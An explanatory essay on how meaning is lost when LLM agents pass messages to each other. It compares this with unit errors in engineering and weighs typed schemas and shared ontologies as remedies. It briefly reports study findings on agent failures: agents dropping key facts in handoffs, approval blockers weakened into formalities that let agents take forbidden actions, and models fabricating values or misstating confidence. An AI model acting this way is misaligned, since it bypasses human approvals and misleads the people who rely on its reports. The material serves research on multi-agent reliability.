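| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The zeros for the single agent follow from the design, since it hands nothing over.

Losing facts led to both missed reviews and unnecessary ones. In one scenario, a company had a hidden owner whom the bank needed to screen. With Qwen and the orchestrator arrangement, this fact disappeared in 8 of the 10 cases where an agent had found it. Nobody screened the owner, and the case was not sent for review when it should have been. In another scenario, the customer's name matched that of a politically exposed person, someone whose public position obliges banks to take extra care. The date of birth and nationality showed that the customer was a different person, but that evidence disappeared in 14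 of 16 cases, and the customer was sent for review unnecessarily. In both scenarios, the deciding agent could not tell that anything was missing from the summary and assumed that the earlier agents had found nothing relevant.

Splitting the work helped agents find relevant facts. Under the orchestrator, Qwen found them in 27 of 100 cases, compared with fewer than 20 when it worked alone, but it then lost them in 22 of those 27 cases.

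The agents performed poorly overall, completing the task and following the policy in only 8 of the 596 episodes in the main comparison. Li and Wang acknowledge that they need a model that can pass the tasks as a single agent. They checked each handoff for set marker words, so a summary that gave the fact in other words could have counted as a loss. They also note that they have not tested the strongest models or better handoff instructions. Even so, the gap between the two models fits the results from AppSci-Bench, where the strongest models never lost the field name.

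Agents can also lose the fact that their sources disagree. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) describes tests in which agents wrote reports from documents containing factual conflicts. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading, the workers collected more of the evidence, but most of the missing evidence was lost between what the workers read and what reached the lead. This happened with all three models tested. The rules divided the documents among the workers, which may explain some of the loss. If one worker reads that a factory opened in 2019 and another reads 2021, neither has any reason to mention a contradiction.

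### How often agents fail by misreading

The experiments above induce the losses they measure, so estimating how often misreadings cause failures in practice requires records of systems at work. Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 such records from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. They placed six of these types under "inter-agent misalignment", which accounts for 32.3% of the failures they counted. System design problems account for 44.2% and poor checking of results for 23.5%.

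The six types that make up the 32.3% are not all cases of agents misunderstanding one another. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from multi-agent failures, comes close to treating them that way when it describes the category as agents failing to track, interpret or respond to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions.

| Type of failure | Share of all failures | Is it a misreading? |
|---|---|---|
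| Action does not match the agent's own reasoning | 13.2% | No. The fault lies within one agent |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | Sometimes. An agent can drift from its goal with or without misreading a message |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Usually. The agent acts on an unclear or incomplete message |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | No. The dialogue restarts and the agents lose their progress |
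| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | No. The agent has the message and does not use it |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | Partly. The sender omits something, and the receiver may fill the gap wrongly |

The most common type of failure in this category is unrelated to how one agent interprets another's messages. Failure to ask for clarification and information withholding together account for just under 8% of all failures. Adding every case of task derailment would bring the total to about 15%, still less than half of the category.

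Those figures may be too low or too high. Some misreadings are probably counted in other categories, for example among the 11.8% of failures in which an agent disobeyed the task specification, since an agent can break a requirement because it misunderstood it. The boundaries between types are also loose. Cemri and colleagues use the failed phone login as an example of withheld information, but the supervisor's failure to ask what "username" meant contributed just as much. Better models could also change the proportions, since the strongest ones lost the field name much less often in AppSci-Bench. Misreadings also tend to persist. Pitre and colleagues found that agents failed to recover or correct course in 94.9% of the failed debates they studied.

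Developers' reports are another way to estimate the problem. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues, which are problem reports written by users and developers, from 21 GitHub projects. A language model and then a human reviewer narrowed these to 944 about several agents working together. The researchers assigned each report to one type, based on the first problem it described.

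Orchestration and execution was the most common category, with 22.0% of the reports. Its most frequent problem was coordination and handoffs, with 62 reports, or about 6.6% of the total. Memory and state problems made up another 14.7%, including 42 reports of context that agents failed to keep or share. The category called "communication issues" made up only 2.6%.

Few of the examples involve a difference in meaning. One developer reported that a sub-agent could not transfer control back to the main agent, which is a failure of the handoff mechanism. In another project, a manager agent sent structured data where the schema expected plain text, a format error that software can detect. A closer example is PraisonAI, a project whose agents kept using the domain example.com after the user had specified a different one. Because example.com is a valid domain name, a format check would not have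 caught the error.

Issue trackers are likely to undercount this kind of failure, because it leaves no error message or stalled program for a developer to report.

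## How a unit error resembles a misread sentence, and how it differs

A misread handoff between agents rarely produces an error message, and neither did the thruster file that misled the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators. In both cases, a receiver working as designed got a well-formed message and acted on a meaning the sender never intended. Engineers know how to prevent unit errors, but the same methods may not work on sentences. The table compares the two failures on six points that affect whether those methods will work.

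| | Thruster file | "Get me to New York next Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| How many readings are possible? | Two plausible ones | No fixed number |
| Does a conversion exist? | Yes, multiply by 4.45 | No |
| Can a parser notice the mismatch? | Not as sent, but it could if each number carried its unit | No |
| Does the error repeat identically? | Yes, by the same factor every time | Not necessarily; it can change with the model and from run to run |
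| Can the receiver ask? | The software could not, though the navigators could | Yes, if it notices a gap |
| Does a specification settle who was wrong? | Yes, it required newton-seconds | Usually not |

Every number in the thruster file was an impulse, so only its scale was uncertain, and the project used only two units of impulse. The New York request has six readings from the three airports and two Tuesdays alone, and three cabin classes would make it eighteen. Nobody can list every reading, because the list would have to include whatever the traveller took for granted and did not mention.

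The traveller may not have decided between Newark and Kennedy, whereas the orbiter's ground software had computed one definite impulse. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) treats uncertainty about what the speaker intends as a separate source of misunderstanding, present before the speaker has chosen any words.

The factor of 4.45 corrects any value in the file without losing information, so the navigators could repair old entries without asking anyone what each firing had done. No formula converts Kennedy to Newark, so a booking agent that discovers its mistake has to go back to the traveller for information the message never contained. The same holds for the weakened blockers in the office experiments. When a handoff describes a missing approval as a formality, the next agent has no way to work out that the approval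 was compulsory.

A parser handles the two messages the same way until a designer adds a field. A unit beside each impulse value would have exposed the orbiter's error. Requiring an airport code lets software reject codes that don't exist, but it would still accept "JFK" if the traveller wanted a different airport.

The unit error was the same size everywhere, so a single test could have revealed it, but a sentence may be read correctly in testing and misread a week later. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) distinguishes vagueness in a result from interpretation variance, where different agents draw different conclusions from the same result. Agents may therefore still interpret a message differently after its vagueness is removed.

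An LLM agent can ask the sender what a request means, in the same language the request arrived in, whereas the navigation program had no way to query a number. This helps only if the agent notices that it is unsure of the meaning.

The specification also showed that the ground software was wrong. No such specification defines "next Tuesday", so the booking agent's reading is as defensible as the planning agent's, and which one is correct depends only on what the traveller meant.

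### Databases that disagree about money and dates

Many failures lie between these two. When companies began to combine databases in the 1980s and 1990s, they found it easy to transfer numbers but not the assumptions behind them. Madnick (1995), in *From VLDB to VMLDB (Very MANY Large Data Bases)*, called those assumptions the context of the data. His simplest example is a price of "23". The receiver cannot tell the currency, whether the price is in thousands, whether it covers one item or a block of shares, or whether it includes tax. Even "23M" is unclear, because some people write M for thousands and MM for millions.

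Madnick compared the entries for Honda in two commercial services, one run from Toronto and the other from London. Both gave a profit of 146,502 and sales of 2,909,574. One gave the end of the reporting period as 28-02-86, and an American reader would see that the day came first because there is no month 28. But a date such as 01/02/03 could mean 2 January 2003, 1 February 2003 or 3 February 2001, and a parser set to any of these formats would accept it.

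The entries for return on equity, a company's profit as a share of its owners' stake, were harder to reconcile. One service gave 0.11, a decimal fraction, and the other gave 19.57, a percentage. On the same scale, the figures were still about 11% and 20% for the same company in the same year. Accountants can define both "return" and "equity" in several ways, and Madnick judged each figure correct in its own context.

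Finding out which definitions the services used took repeated calls. Local support staff passed the question to a data expert who didn't know, and it then went up through the headquarters staff. One of the companies had bought some of its data from another firm and could not say how that firm had calculated it. Even knowing both definitions, nobody could convert 11% into 20% without the underlying accounts.

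Where a conversion did exist, Madnick and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted software to apply it. *Context interchange* (Goh, Madnick and Siegel, 1994) describes this approach, which they called context interchange. *Context Interchange: New Features and Formalisms* (Goh, Bressan and colleagues, 1997) presents a later version with a worked example. A user wants to know which companies earned more than they spent. One database lists revenue in each company's home currency, with yen in thousands. The other lists expenses in dollars. The Japanese telephone company NTT has revenue of 1,000,000 in the first and expenses of 5,000,000 in the second, so it appears to have lost money, and a plain query returns an empty list.

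An empty list is a perfectly valid answer, so nothing alerts the user. The real comparison is

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.0096 = 9,600,000 dollars

against expenses of 5,000,000. In the proposed system, each database declares its own currency and scale, and so does the user. A program called a context mediator compares the declarations and rewrites the query before it runs. It leaves dollar figures alone, multiplies yen figures by 1,000 and the exchange rate, and applies only the exchange rate to other currencies.

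If each database declares its own context, nobody has to list the conflicts between each pair. Twenty databases need only twenty declarations, even though 190 pairs might disagree. Sciore and colleagues (1994) argued more generally that once such context is explicit, a database system can determine automatically whether an exchange of data is meaningful.

The mediator's conversions are less reliable than the orbiter's fixed factor of 4.45 because exchange rates change and the system has to fetch them from a third source. Declarations also go out of date. Madnick imagined the Paris stock exchange switching from French francs to the European Currency Unit with no visible change in its price feed, which had never included the currency. A mediator relying on the old declaration would then produce wrong values without any sign of an error.

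### A fuel factor without its unit

People passing numbers to each other can make the same mistake even though they are free to ask. On 23 July 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767, later known as the Gimli Glider, ran out of fuel on its way from Montreal to Edmonton, and its captain glided it to an emergency landing at Gimli, Manitoba. *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) describes how the crew and mechanics came to load a quarter of the fuel they needed.

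The cockpit fuel gauges were blank, so the mechanics in Montreal measured the depth of fuel in the tanks with measuring sticks and converted it to 7,682 litres. The flight plan gave the required fuel in kilograms, because the 767 was a metric aircraft in a fleet that otherwise used pounds. To turn litres into weight, the first officer asked the fueller for the "specific gravity" and received the figure 1.77, with nothing to say what it measured. It was the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds. Lockwood reconstructed the likely calculation:

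| Step | As calculated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already on board | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597, taken for kilograms | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Weight to add | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Volume to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,916 litres | 16,120 ÷ 1.77 × 2.2 = 20,036 litres |

The fueller rounded the volume up to 5,000 litres, so the aircraft left with about 10,200 kg of fuel, less than half of the 22,300 kg in the flight plan. Pearson had checked the sums and correctly found them "mathematically accurate". Checking arithmetic cannot reveal a wrong unit, because the numbers come out the same whether they are labelled pounds or kilograms.

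At the stop in Ottawa, Pearson asked for a second measurement. The tanks held 11,430 litres, and multiplying by the fueller's factor of 1.78 gave just over 20,000, which a technician later described as "units of fuel". The crew accepted the figure because it was what they expected after the first leg. Using the same method again produced the same error, as it would have done in the orbiter's ground software.

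Unlike the orbiter's file, this message contained a clue to the error. Specific gravity is the ratio of a liquid's density to that of water, and jet fuel is lighter than water, so its specific gravity must be below 1. Air Canada's manual gave 0.80. Anyone who applied the definition could have rejected 1.77 at once, but the company's fuelling form used the term for pounds per litre, which produced the right answer on most of the fleet.

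The people in the cockpit could also have asked about the conversion factor. One mechanic thought the result needed roughly halving to give kilograms, but he didn't have the exact figure and left the calculation to the others. Captain Weir, who had flown the aircraft in from Edmonton, knew that the metric factor was about 0.8, and he had talked to Pearson about the fuel system that same day. Nobody asked him about the factor because nobody in Montreal realized they needed to.

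It is harder to say who was wrong here than in the orbiter's case. The manual and the form conflicted, Air Canada had never asked its supplier in Ottawa for a figure in kilograms per litre, and the fuelling companies had kept supplying the old figure. Lockwood held them all responsible. He also called the popular explanation of a "metric mix-up" simplistic and inaccurate. Air Canada's rules forbade departure with every fuel gauge blank, so nobody should have been doing the calculation.

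### How likely is "likely"?

Words such as "likely" fall between a number and a sentence. They express a probability on a familiar scale, from 0 to 100%, but nothing fixes where each word belongs on it. Suppose a traveller writes that she will "likely" finish her meeting by three, meaning a 65% chance. Her booking agent, which buys the non-refundable four o'clock ticket only if the chance is at least 75%, takes "likely" to mean 80% and buys the ticket.

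Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California reports in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (USC Viterbi, 2026) that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while people take it to mean 65%. The underlying study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, agreed with people on the meaning of some words for probability but not others.

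People disagree widely about what probability words mean. In research collected in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), interpretations of "possible" range from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same word to mean a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are severe. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, the public's figures for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters put it at 50% or less. One forecaster took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The two groups' averages matched well, but that is little help to someone reading a single forecast by one forecaster.

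In the broadest recent comparison, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models what number each of 11 probability expressions meant, ten times per model, and compared the answers with a summary of 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was at "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People's answers to that word cluster near zero and near fifty, so few people give an answer close to the human average.

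For most other words, the models' figures were somewhat higher than people's. Petridis and colleagues do not report as wide a gap for "likely" as Kejriwal does. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, a difference of about 11 points. Less than half of that difference comes from "likely", so the gap for that word is around five points. The human figures come from different studies, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

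Petridis and colleagues also measured how much error a model introduces when it turns a number into a word and back. They gave each model a number and asked for a word that fitted, then asked the same model in a separate query what number the word stood for. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15, and Meta's small Llama3-8B by 27.7. A model that always answered 50 would have been off by 25.

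Some of this loss is unavoidable because a model uses few words for many numbers. GPT-5.4 returned only nine distinct values in the whole test, so its average error would have been at least 2.8 points even with perfect consistency. Its actual error was 5.0 points. This was also an easy handoff, with the same model at both ends.

Asking a model to explain its number usually made its answers more consistent across runs, but it increased the differences between models. It also introduced new mistakes. In one run, the small model GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Petridis and colleagues used a single wording for each prompt and presented the words without surrounding text. Context would probably add to the spread, since earlier research they cite found that models give the same expression a higher number when they believe the statement attached to it.

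One could still try to build a conversion table for expressions of confidence. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human values for 115 expressions, each averaged over about 336 ratings, and tested whether the values of the words a model chose predicted when its answers were right. They did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues then fitted a value to each expression from a model's own record of right and wrong answers, and these values predicted correctness better. The fitted values work like conversion factors, but unlike 4.45, the factor for converting pounds-force to newtons, they hold only on average, and a developer has to estimate them again for every model.

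Publishing an official table of definitions does not ensure that readers use it. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* that the European Commission has standard definitions for words such as "rare" and "common" in descriptions of medical risk, but that patients interpret these words differently.

### What can be settled before anything is sent

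Designers can prevent a mismatch to the extent that they can list the possible readings and map them to one another. They can then require the sender to choose one reading and have software convert it when the receiver uses another.

Pounds and kilograms meet both conditions, because the possible units can be listed and one can be converted to the other. So do yen and dollars if an exchange rate is available, and an ambiguous date if its format is sent with it. The New York airports can be listed, and a required field can make the planning agent choose one of the three codes, but if it chooses the wrong one, the booking agent cannot calculate the right one from it. Similarly, a service can label which definition of return on equity it uses, but the reader cannot derive one ratio from the other. The word "likely" can be converted to a number only as an average with a wide spread, so a sender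 who has a number would do better to send it.

The list does not capture the traveller's unspoken assumptions. For cases like these, *Prospective Interpretation Risk* proposes estimating, before sending a message, how likely the particular receiver is to misread it, and using the estimate to decide how to communicate. This may reduce the number of mismatches, but it does not identify the right reading.

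Passing the test does not mean that anyone will do the work. Nobody converted the orbiter's units, even though any engineering handbook gives the conversion and the specification already required one of the two.

A single handoff can contain both kinds of problem. In the vendor example, the missing approval either forbids sending the summary or doesn't, and a designer can require the sender to say which. But the designer can't list in advance which other details from the security review the next agent will need.

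## The case for typed messages and enforced schemas

Supporters of typed messages want the receiver to interpret as little as possible. The sender declares what each part of a message is in a form that software can check, and the software rejects anything that does not fit. The orbiter's programmers had a written specification but overlooked it. A type puts the same agreement into the code or the message, where a violation stops the program.

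Microsoft researcher Andrew Kennedy used the orbiter to make this case in *Units of Measure in F#* (2008), a post introducing unit checking in Microsoft's F# programming language. He thought NASA's engineers could "in all likelihood" have prevented the loss if their programming languages had let them label numbers with units and have software check the labels.

### Why a dimension check is not enough

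Most programming languages treat a number as just a number, so nothing in the program distinguishes ten seconds from ten kilograms. A dimension check adds the kind of quantity. Physicists build dimensions out of a few basic ones, such as mass (M), length (L) and time (T). Force is mass times acceleration, which gives it the dimension MLT⁻², and impulse is force multiplied by time:

MLT⁻² × T = MLT⁻¹

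Adding or comparing two quantities makes sense only if their dimensions match, as Kennedy (1997) explains in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*. A dimension check would therefore stop a programmer from adding a force to an impulse. It would have missed the orbiter's error, because pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse and so have the same dimension, MLT⁻¹.

Kennedy's answer was to make the unit part of the number's type, which determines what a program may do with the number. In F#, the programmer declares units such as `kg`, `m`, `s` and `lbf`, defines the newton, `N`, as `kg m/s^2`, and then writes a unit beside each constant, as in `10.0<lbf s>`. The compiler, which translates the code into a runnable program, works out the units of everything calculated from those constants.

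*Units of Measure*, a chapter of the F# language specification, gives the rules for adding quantities with units. Before it allows an addition, the compiler expands abbreviations, cancels what it can and compares the two units. If a program adds a value in `N s` to one in `lbf s`, the compiler expands `N s` to `kg m/s` but leaves `lbf s` as it is, because the declarations don't break it down further. The units differ, so the compiler reports an error and the program never runs.

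F# does not allow conversion factors in unit definitions, so the compiler treats the pound-force and the newton as unrelated, like the metre and the second. To convert between them, the programmer defines a constant measured in newtons per pound-force and multiplies by it:

10 lbf·s × 4.45 N/lbf = 44.5 N·s

The compiler checks that the pound-forces cancel, but not that the conversion factor of 4.45 is correct. If the programmer typed 44.5 instead, the result would have the right unit but be ten times too large.

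Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, mentions a unit error in the Weather Research and Forecasting model, where an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. A units checker for Fortran code found it. In Allen's design, programmers declare conversions in one place and the software tests whether the declarations agree. Suppose someone declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres. The first two declarations imply that a yard is 0.9144 metres, so the software rejects the set. The test depends on overlapping declarations, so it would miss the error if the third declaration were the only one for the yard.

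#### What the labels can and cannot prove

Kennedy proved that if a program passes his unit check, its behaviour does not depend on the units it uses. For example, a function that squares a mass returns 9 kg² for 3 kg. In pounds, at 2.2 to the kilogram, the input is 6.6 and the output is 43.56, which is 9 multiplied by 2.2 twice. Conversions complicate the result, because a program that converts metres to feet depends on the length of each unit. Allen proves that Kennedy's result still holds for programs with conversions, provided that they refer to no fixed amount of any unit and that a change of scale affects all units of the same dimension equally.

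The proof holds only if the labels are correct. If a programmer writes `N s` beside a thruster figure that is in pound-force seconds, the units will be consistent in every later step, but the answer will be wrong.

Unit definitions can themselves be wrong, and F#'s own documentation has included two incorrect definitions of the newton. An older edition of Microsoft's guide, *Units of Measure (F#)*, defines it as `kg m / s`, which is the unit of impulse. A program that used this definition would accept an impulse where it needed a force. The language specification gives `kg / m s^2`, which F# reads as kilograms divided by both metres and seconds squared, the unit of pressure. The compiler accepts both because it has no independent definition of the newton to check them against.

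### What happens when a number leaves the program

F# removes units of measure when it compiles a program, so checking them does not slow the program down. Microsoft's current guide, *Units of Measure*, states that because the units are lost at run time, a programmer can't write a function that prints a number's unit. A number that the program writes to a file also has no unit label unless the programmer adds one, and the program that reads the file has to supply a unit of its own.

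Microsoft's guide includes a program that does this with a temperature. It asks the user for a figure in degrees Fahrenheit, reads the input as a plain number, and multiplies it by `1.0<degF>` to give it a unit. If the user types 90, the program prints 32.22 degrees Celsius. If the user typed a Celsius temperature by mistake, the program would still label it Fahrenheit and convert it.

In his slides *Types for Units-of-Measure in F#*, Kennedy reports that early users inside Microsoft asked for a way to assert the unit of a value that came from outside code. He thought the language should control such assertions so that programmers could not use them to relabel values at will.

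The orbiter's two programs exchanged data through a file, so unit types within each program would not have been enough. Lockheed Martin's program could have labelled its impulses `lbf s`, JPL's could have labelled the incoming numbers `N s`, and both would have compiled. Kennedy's claim about the accident is right if the routine that wrote the file would have accepted only newton-seconds, because the ground software would then not have compiled until someone added the conversion. But a programmer would first have had to copy the unit from the specification that the team overlooked. With unit types, one person has to read the specification correctly once, and the compiler then checks everyone else's code against it.

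The other solution is to send the unit with the number. Software that expects newton-seconds checks that the unit is one of impulse and converts the value if necessary. In every row below, the thrusters delivered 10 pound-force seconds, which is 44.5 newton-seconds.

| What the file contains | What the receiving software does | Value it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Assumes newton-seconds | 10 N·s (wrong) |
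| 10 lbf.s | Recognises the unit and converts | 44.5 N·s (right) |
| 10 lbf | Rejects it, because a force is not an impulse | None |
| 10 N.s | Accepts the false tag | 10 N·s (wrong) |

Designers disagree about the second row. Kennedy noted in 1997 that a compiler could insert conversions automatically, but in his later slides he asked whether it was harmful for software to add arithmetic that the programmer had not written. Allen's system could convert between metres and feet, but he treats adding them as an error unless the programmer requests the conversion. Either policy, applied to the file that passed between organisations, would have prevented the orbiter's error. A receiver that rejected pound-force seconds would have raised an alarm when the navigators loaded the first usable file.

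### How common unit errors are, and who uses the checks

Unit errors are common enough in working code to justify such checks, although the figures are rough. In *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017) analysed 213 open-source robotics systems containing more than 900,000 lines of code. Their tool doesn't need programmers to label their code. Someone records once which units the fields in shared libraries use, and the tool tracks those values through any program that uses the libraries. It found inconsistencies in 11% of the systems, or about 23. Of its high-confidence findings, 87% were genuine, and the robot developers they surveyed called the inconsistencies "problematic".

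That 11% could be too high, because some of the flagged lines are false alarms. It could also be too low. Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018) found that, outside the shared libraries, the tool assigned units to only a small fraction of the variables that held physical quantities, so it probably missed errors there. The tool also relies on dimensional analysis, which is better at catching a speed added to a distance than a mix-up between two units of impulse.

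Other faults come from reusing code, as the orbiter's did. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025), which covers programs built on the Robot Operating System, includes three bugs that arose when developers reused a program on different hardware without adapting it properly. A unit check would catch such a bug only if the old and new hardware used different units and somebody had labelled the units of both.

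Programmers have many unit libraries to choose from. In *Quantity Checking through Unit of Measurement Libraries*, McKeever, Paçaci and Bennich-Björkman examined prominent ones for the most popular programming languages. They found that each had its own features and that there was no common core, which made the libraries hard to use together and discouraged adoption. They argued that developers did not need another library and that researchers should first find out what developers wanted. They also believed that unit errors were recurrent and under-reported, but described the evidence as anecdotal. *A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* (2022) cites a later survey by Salah and McKeever whose title refers to the "lack of adoption" of these libraries.

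The lack of a common core is a particular problem for messages, because a sender and receiver that use different libraries need a shared way to write the unit.

The people who tried F#'s units inside Microsoft were more positive. They worked on machine learning, games, physics simulation and finance, and Kennedy reported that the checks caught real unit errors in their code. But they were colleagues testing a new feature, so their experience is weak evidence of whether other programmers would make the effort to use it.

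### What a schema guarantees in an agent's message

Agents exchange names, dates and choices as well as physical quantities, so developers need a way to assign types to these too. A common one is JSON Schema, a standard language for describing what a JSON message must contain. For example, a schema could require the planning agent to send its New York request in specific fields.

| Rule in the schema | Message it blocks | Wrong message it accepts |
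|---|---|---|
| The message must include a departure date | One with no date | One with the date of the wrong Tuesday |
| The number of passengers must be a whole number of at least 1 | "two", or 0 | 1, when two people are travelling |
| The airport must be JFK, LGA or EWR | "New York" | JFK, when the traveller wants Newark |

A schema can also describe each field in words, for example "impulse in newton-seconds". The validator, the software that checks messages against the schema, does not test whether a value fits this description. An LLM filling in the message can read the description, which makes it more useful than separate documentation, but the LLM can still overlook it. For software to check the unit, the schema needs a dedicated unit field with a list of permitted values.

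Developers enforce a schema in several ways. The weakest is to ask for JSON in the prompt and hope the model complies. A stricter method is to validate the finished message and send it back with an error if it breaks a rule. The strictest is constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing an invalid message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* covers the first method under prompting and the last under the ways a model generates text.

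#### How constrained decoding works

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software selects one. With constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema. If A is the set of those tokens, the software replaces the model's probability p(t) for each token t in A with

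p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (sum of p(a) over every a in A)

and sets the probability of every other token to zero.

Suppose the traveller asked only for "New York" and the planning agent is now filling in the airport field. The probabilities below are invented, and each answer counts as one token to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Next token | Model's probability | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 70% | 0% |
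| JFK | 15% | 50% |
| EWR | 9% | 30% |
| LGA | 6% | 20% |

The message will now contain a permitted airport code unless the model hits its length limit before finishing. But the 70% for "New York" was the best sign that the traveller had not chosen an airport, and the constraint removed it. If the software selects JFK, the booking agent cannot tell from the message whether the traveller asked for it.

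Typed tool calls apply the same idea to actions. A tool that an agent reaches through MCP comes with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. Software can therefore block calls to nonexistent tools and calls that omit a required input. But these checks can't detect that an agent chose the wrong tool. For example, an agent might send someone $30 when it should have requested the money, and the call would pass if both tools require only a person and an amount.

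#### Valid messages with the wrong content

The misreading test by Yang and colleagues gives an idea of how often a schema-valid answer can be wrong, because choosing a task from a short list is much like filling in a field with a fixed set of values. Some of the errors depended on the order of the options, so rearranging the permitted values in a schema may change which one a model chooses.

The handoffs in the office experiment by Sun and colleagues were also partly structured. Even so, blockers often weakened when a model rewrote them, but never when the original fields were passed on unchanged. This is a reason to have software copy fields from one message to the next instead of having a model fill them in again each time. Because the handoffs mixed fields with prose, the experiment can't show how often a field would be wrong on its own.

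### When the sender fills in a field because it must

A required field must be filled in even when the sender doesn't know the correct value. Suppose the schema for the thruster file had a unit field whose only permitted value was "N.s". Constrained decoding would always output "N.s", even if the number beside it was in pound-force seconds, so the receiver couldn't use the tag to check the unit. The orbiter's navigators were in the same position, because the specification already stated that every number was in newton-seconds.

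This objection is more serious for LLM agents than for thruster software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as prone to fabricating answers and says they frequently misstate their confidence. A model required to supply a unit tag will supply one even if it has to invent it, and a reader can't tell an invented tag from a real one.

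Supporters of typed messages can reply that a better schema would let the sender mark a value as unknown. The unit field could list "N.s", "lbf.s" and "unknown", and the airport field could include "not specified". In the example above, the model could then put some of its 70% on "not specified", and the booking software could block the purchase until someone chose an airport. However, a model that selects "not specified" too readily will delay bookings that it could have made.

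A second reply is that the model should not write the unit. The thruster's manufacturer knew which unit its equation produced, and an airline's reservation system records the currency of its fares. If the program that produces a value attaches the unit, other software can copy both into every later message. Kennedy's wish to control unit assertions follows the same reasoning. Someone still has to label a number that arrives without a unit, but a developer can confine that step to a few places and check them carefully.

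Software can also compare two values in the same message. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg, so an impulse of 10 newton-seconds should change its velocity by about 16 mm/s. If the message also gave a change of 71 mm/s, a simple rule could reject the message. This works only if the sender obtained the two figures separately. If a program calculated the velocity change from the mislabelled impulse, both values would be wrong but consistent, and the rule would miss the error.

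None of these replies fully covers the traveller's request, because no program computed what she wanted. The planning agent has to turn her sentence into fields, a step called extraction, and it can misread "next Tuesday". The typed message moves the guess from the booking agent to the planning agent. That is still an improvement, because the planning agent can look for clues in its conversation with the traveller, which the booking agent would never see.

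### When both sides accept the same word

The other main objection concerns fields that the sender fills in honestly. Suppose a customer-service agent reports a fault to a repair agent with the field "priority: high". The first agent has three levels, low, medium and high, and uses "high" for faults that someone must fix today. The repair agent's own system also has "urgent" and "critical" above "high", so it schedules the job for later in the week. The value is valid in both systems, and neither agent has made a mistake by its own rules.

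No conversion factor connects the two scales. The levels have an order but no unit, so nobody can calculate how much more urgent "high" is than "medium". Even among physical measurements, Allen's theory covers only scales that differ by a multiplying factor. He leaves temperature scales, which also have different zero points, and decibels for later work.

The best reply is to replace the label with something both agents can test. A deadline of 17:00 on 9 October, with a time zone, means the same to both, and software can compare it with the clock. The agent could also send the number of customers affected, or a yes-or-no field stating whether the repair must finish before other work can start. Sun and colleagues' repairs to damaged handoffs support this approach, since restoring the explicit stop status was enough to end the forbidden actions, at least for an executor told to respect it.

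A required deadline field works when the sender knows the deadline. If the customer said only that the fault was "pretty important", the field would make the sending agent invent a time, and the repair agent would treat it as real. A deadline also doesn't settle which of two faults due at 17:00 the repair agent should fix first. For that, the agents still need a word like "high", and somebody has to define it for both of them.

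## The case for shared ontologies

The service agent and the repair agent scheduled the same job for different days because they had no common definition of "high". Supporters of shared ontologies argue that most schema fields have this problem. A schema fixes the values a field may hold, but the agents also need to agree on what those values refer to.

*A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) gives the standard definition of an ontology: "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is a simplified view of a subject area, made up of the objects people assume to exist there and the relations between them. For a repair firm, the objects might be customers, faults and technicians, and one relation might be "technician attends fault". Every programmer at the firm works from such a view, usually without writing it down, and an ontology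 is a written version of that view.

### What a definition adds to a field

Gruber's definitions combine text for human readers with axioms, which are logical statements that limit how a program may use a term. One of his examples defines what it means for two parts of a machine to be connected:

connects(x, y) ⇒ component(x) ∧ component(y) ∧ ¬subpart-of(x, y) ∧ ¬subpart-of(y, x)

The axiom is that if x connects to y, then both are components and neither is part of the other. A schema could require a message to name two components from a permitted list, but it would accept a message that connects a gearbox to one of its own gears, because both are on the list. A program with the axiom and a record of which parts belong to which could reject that message.

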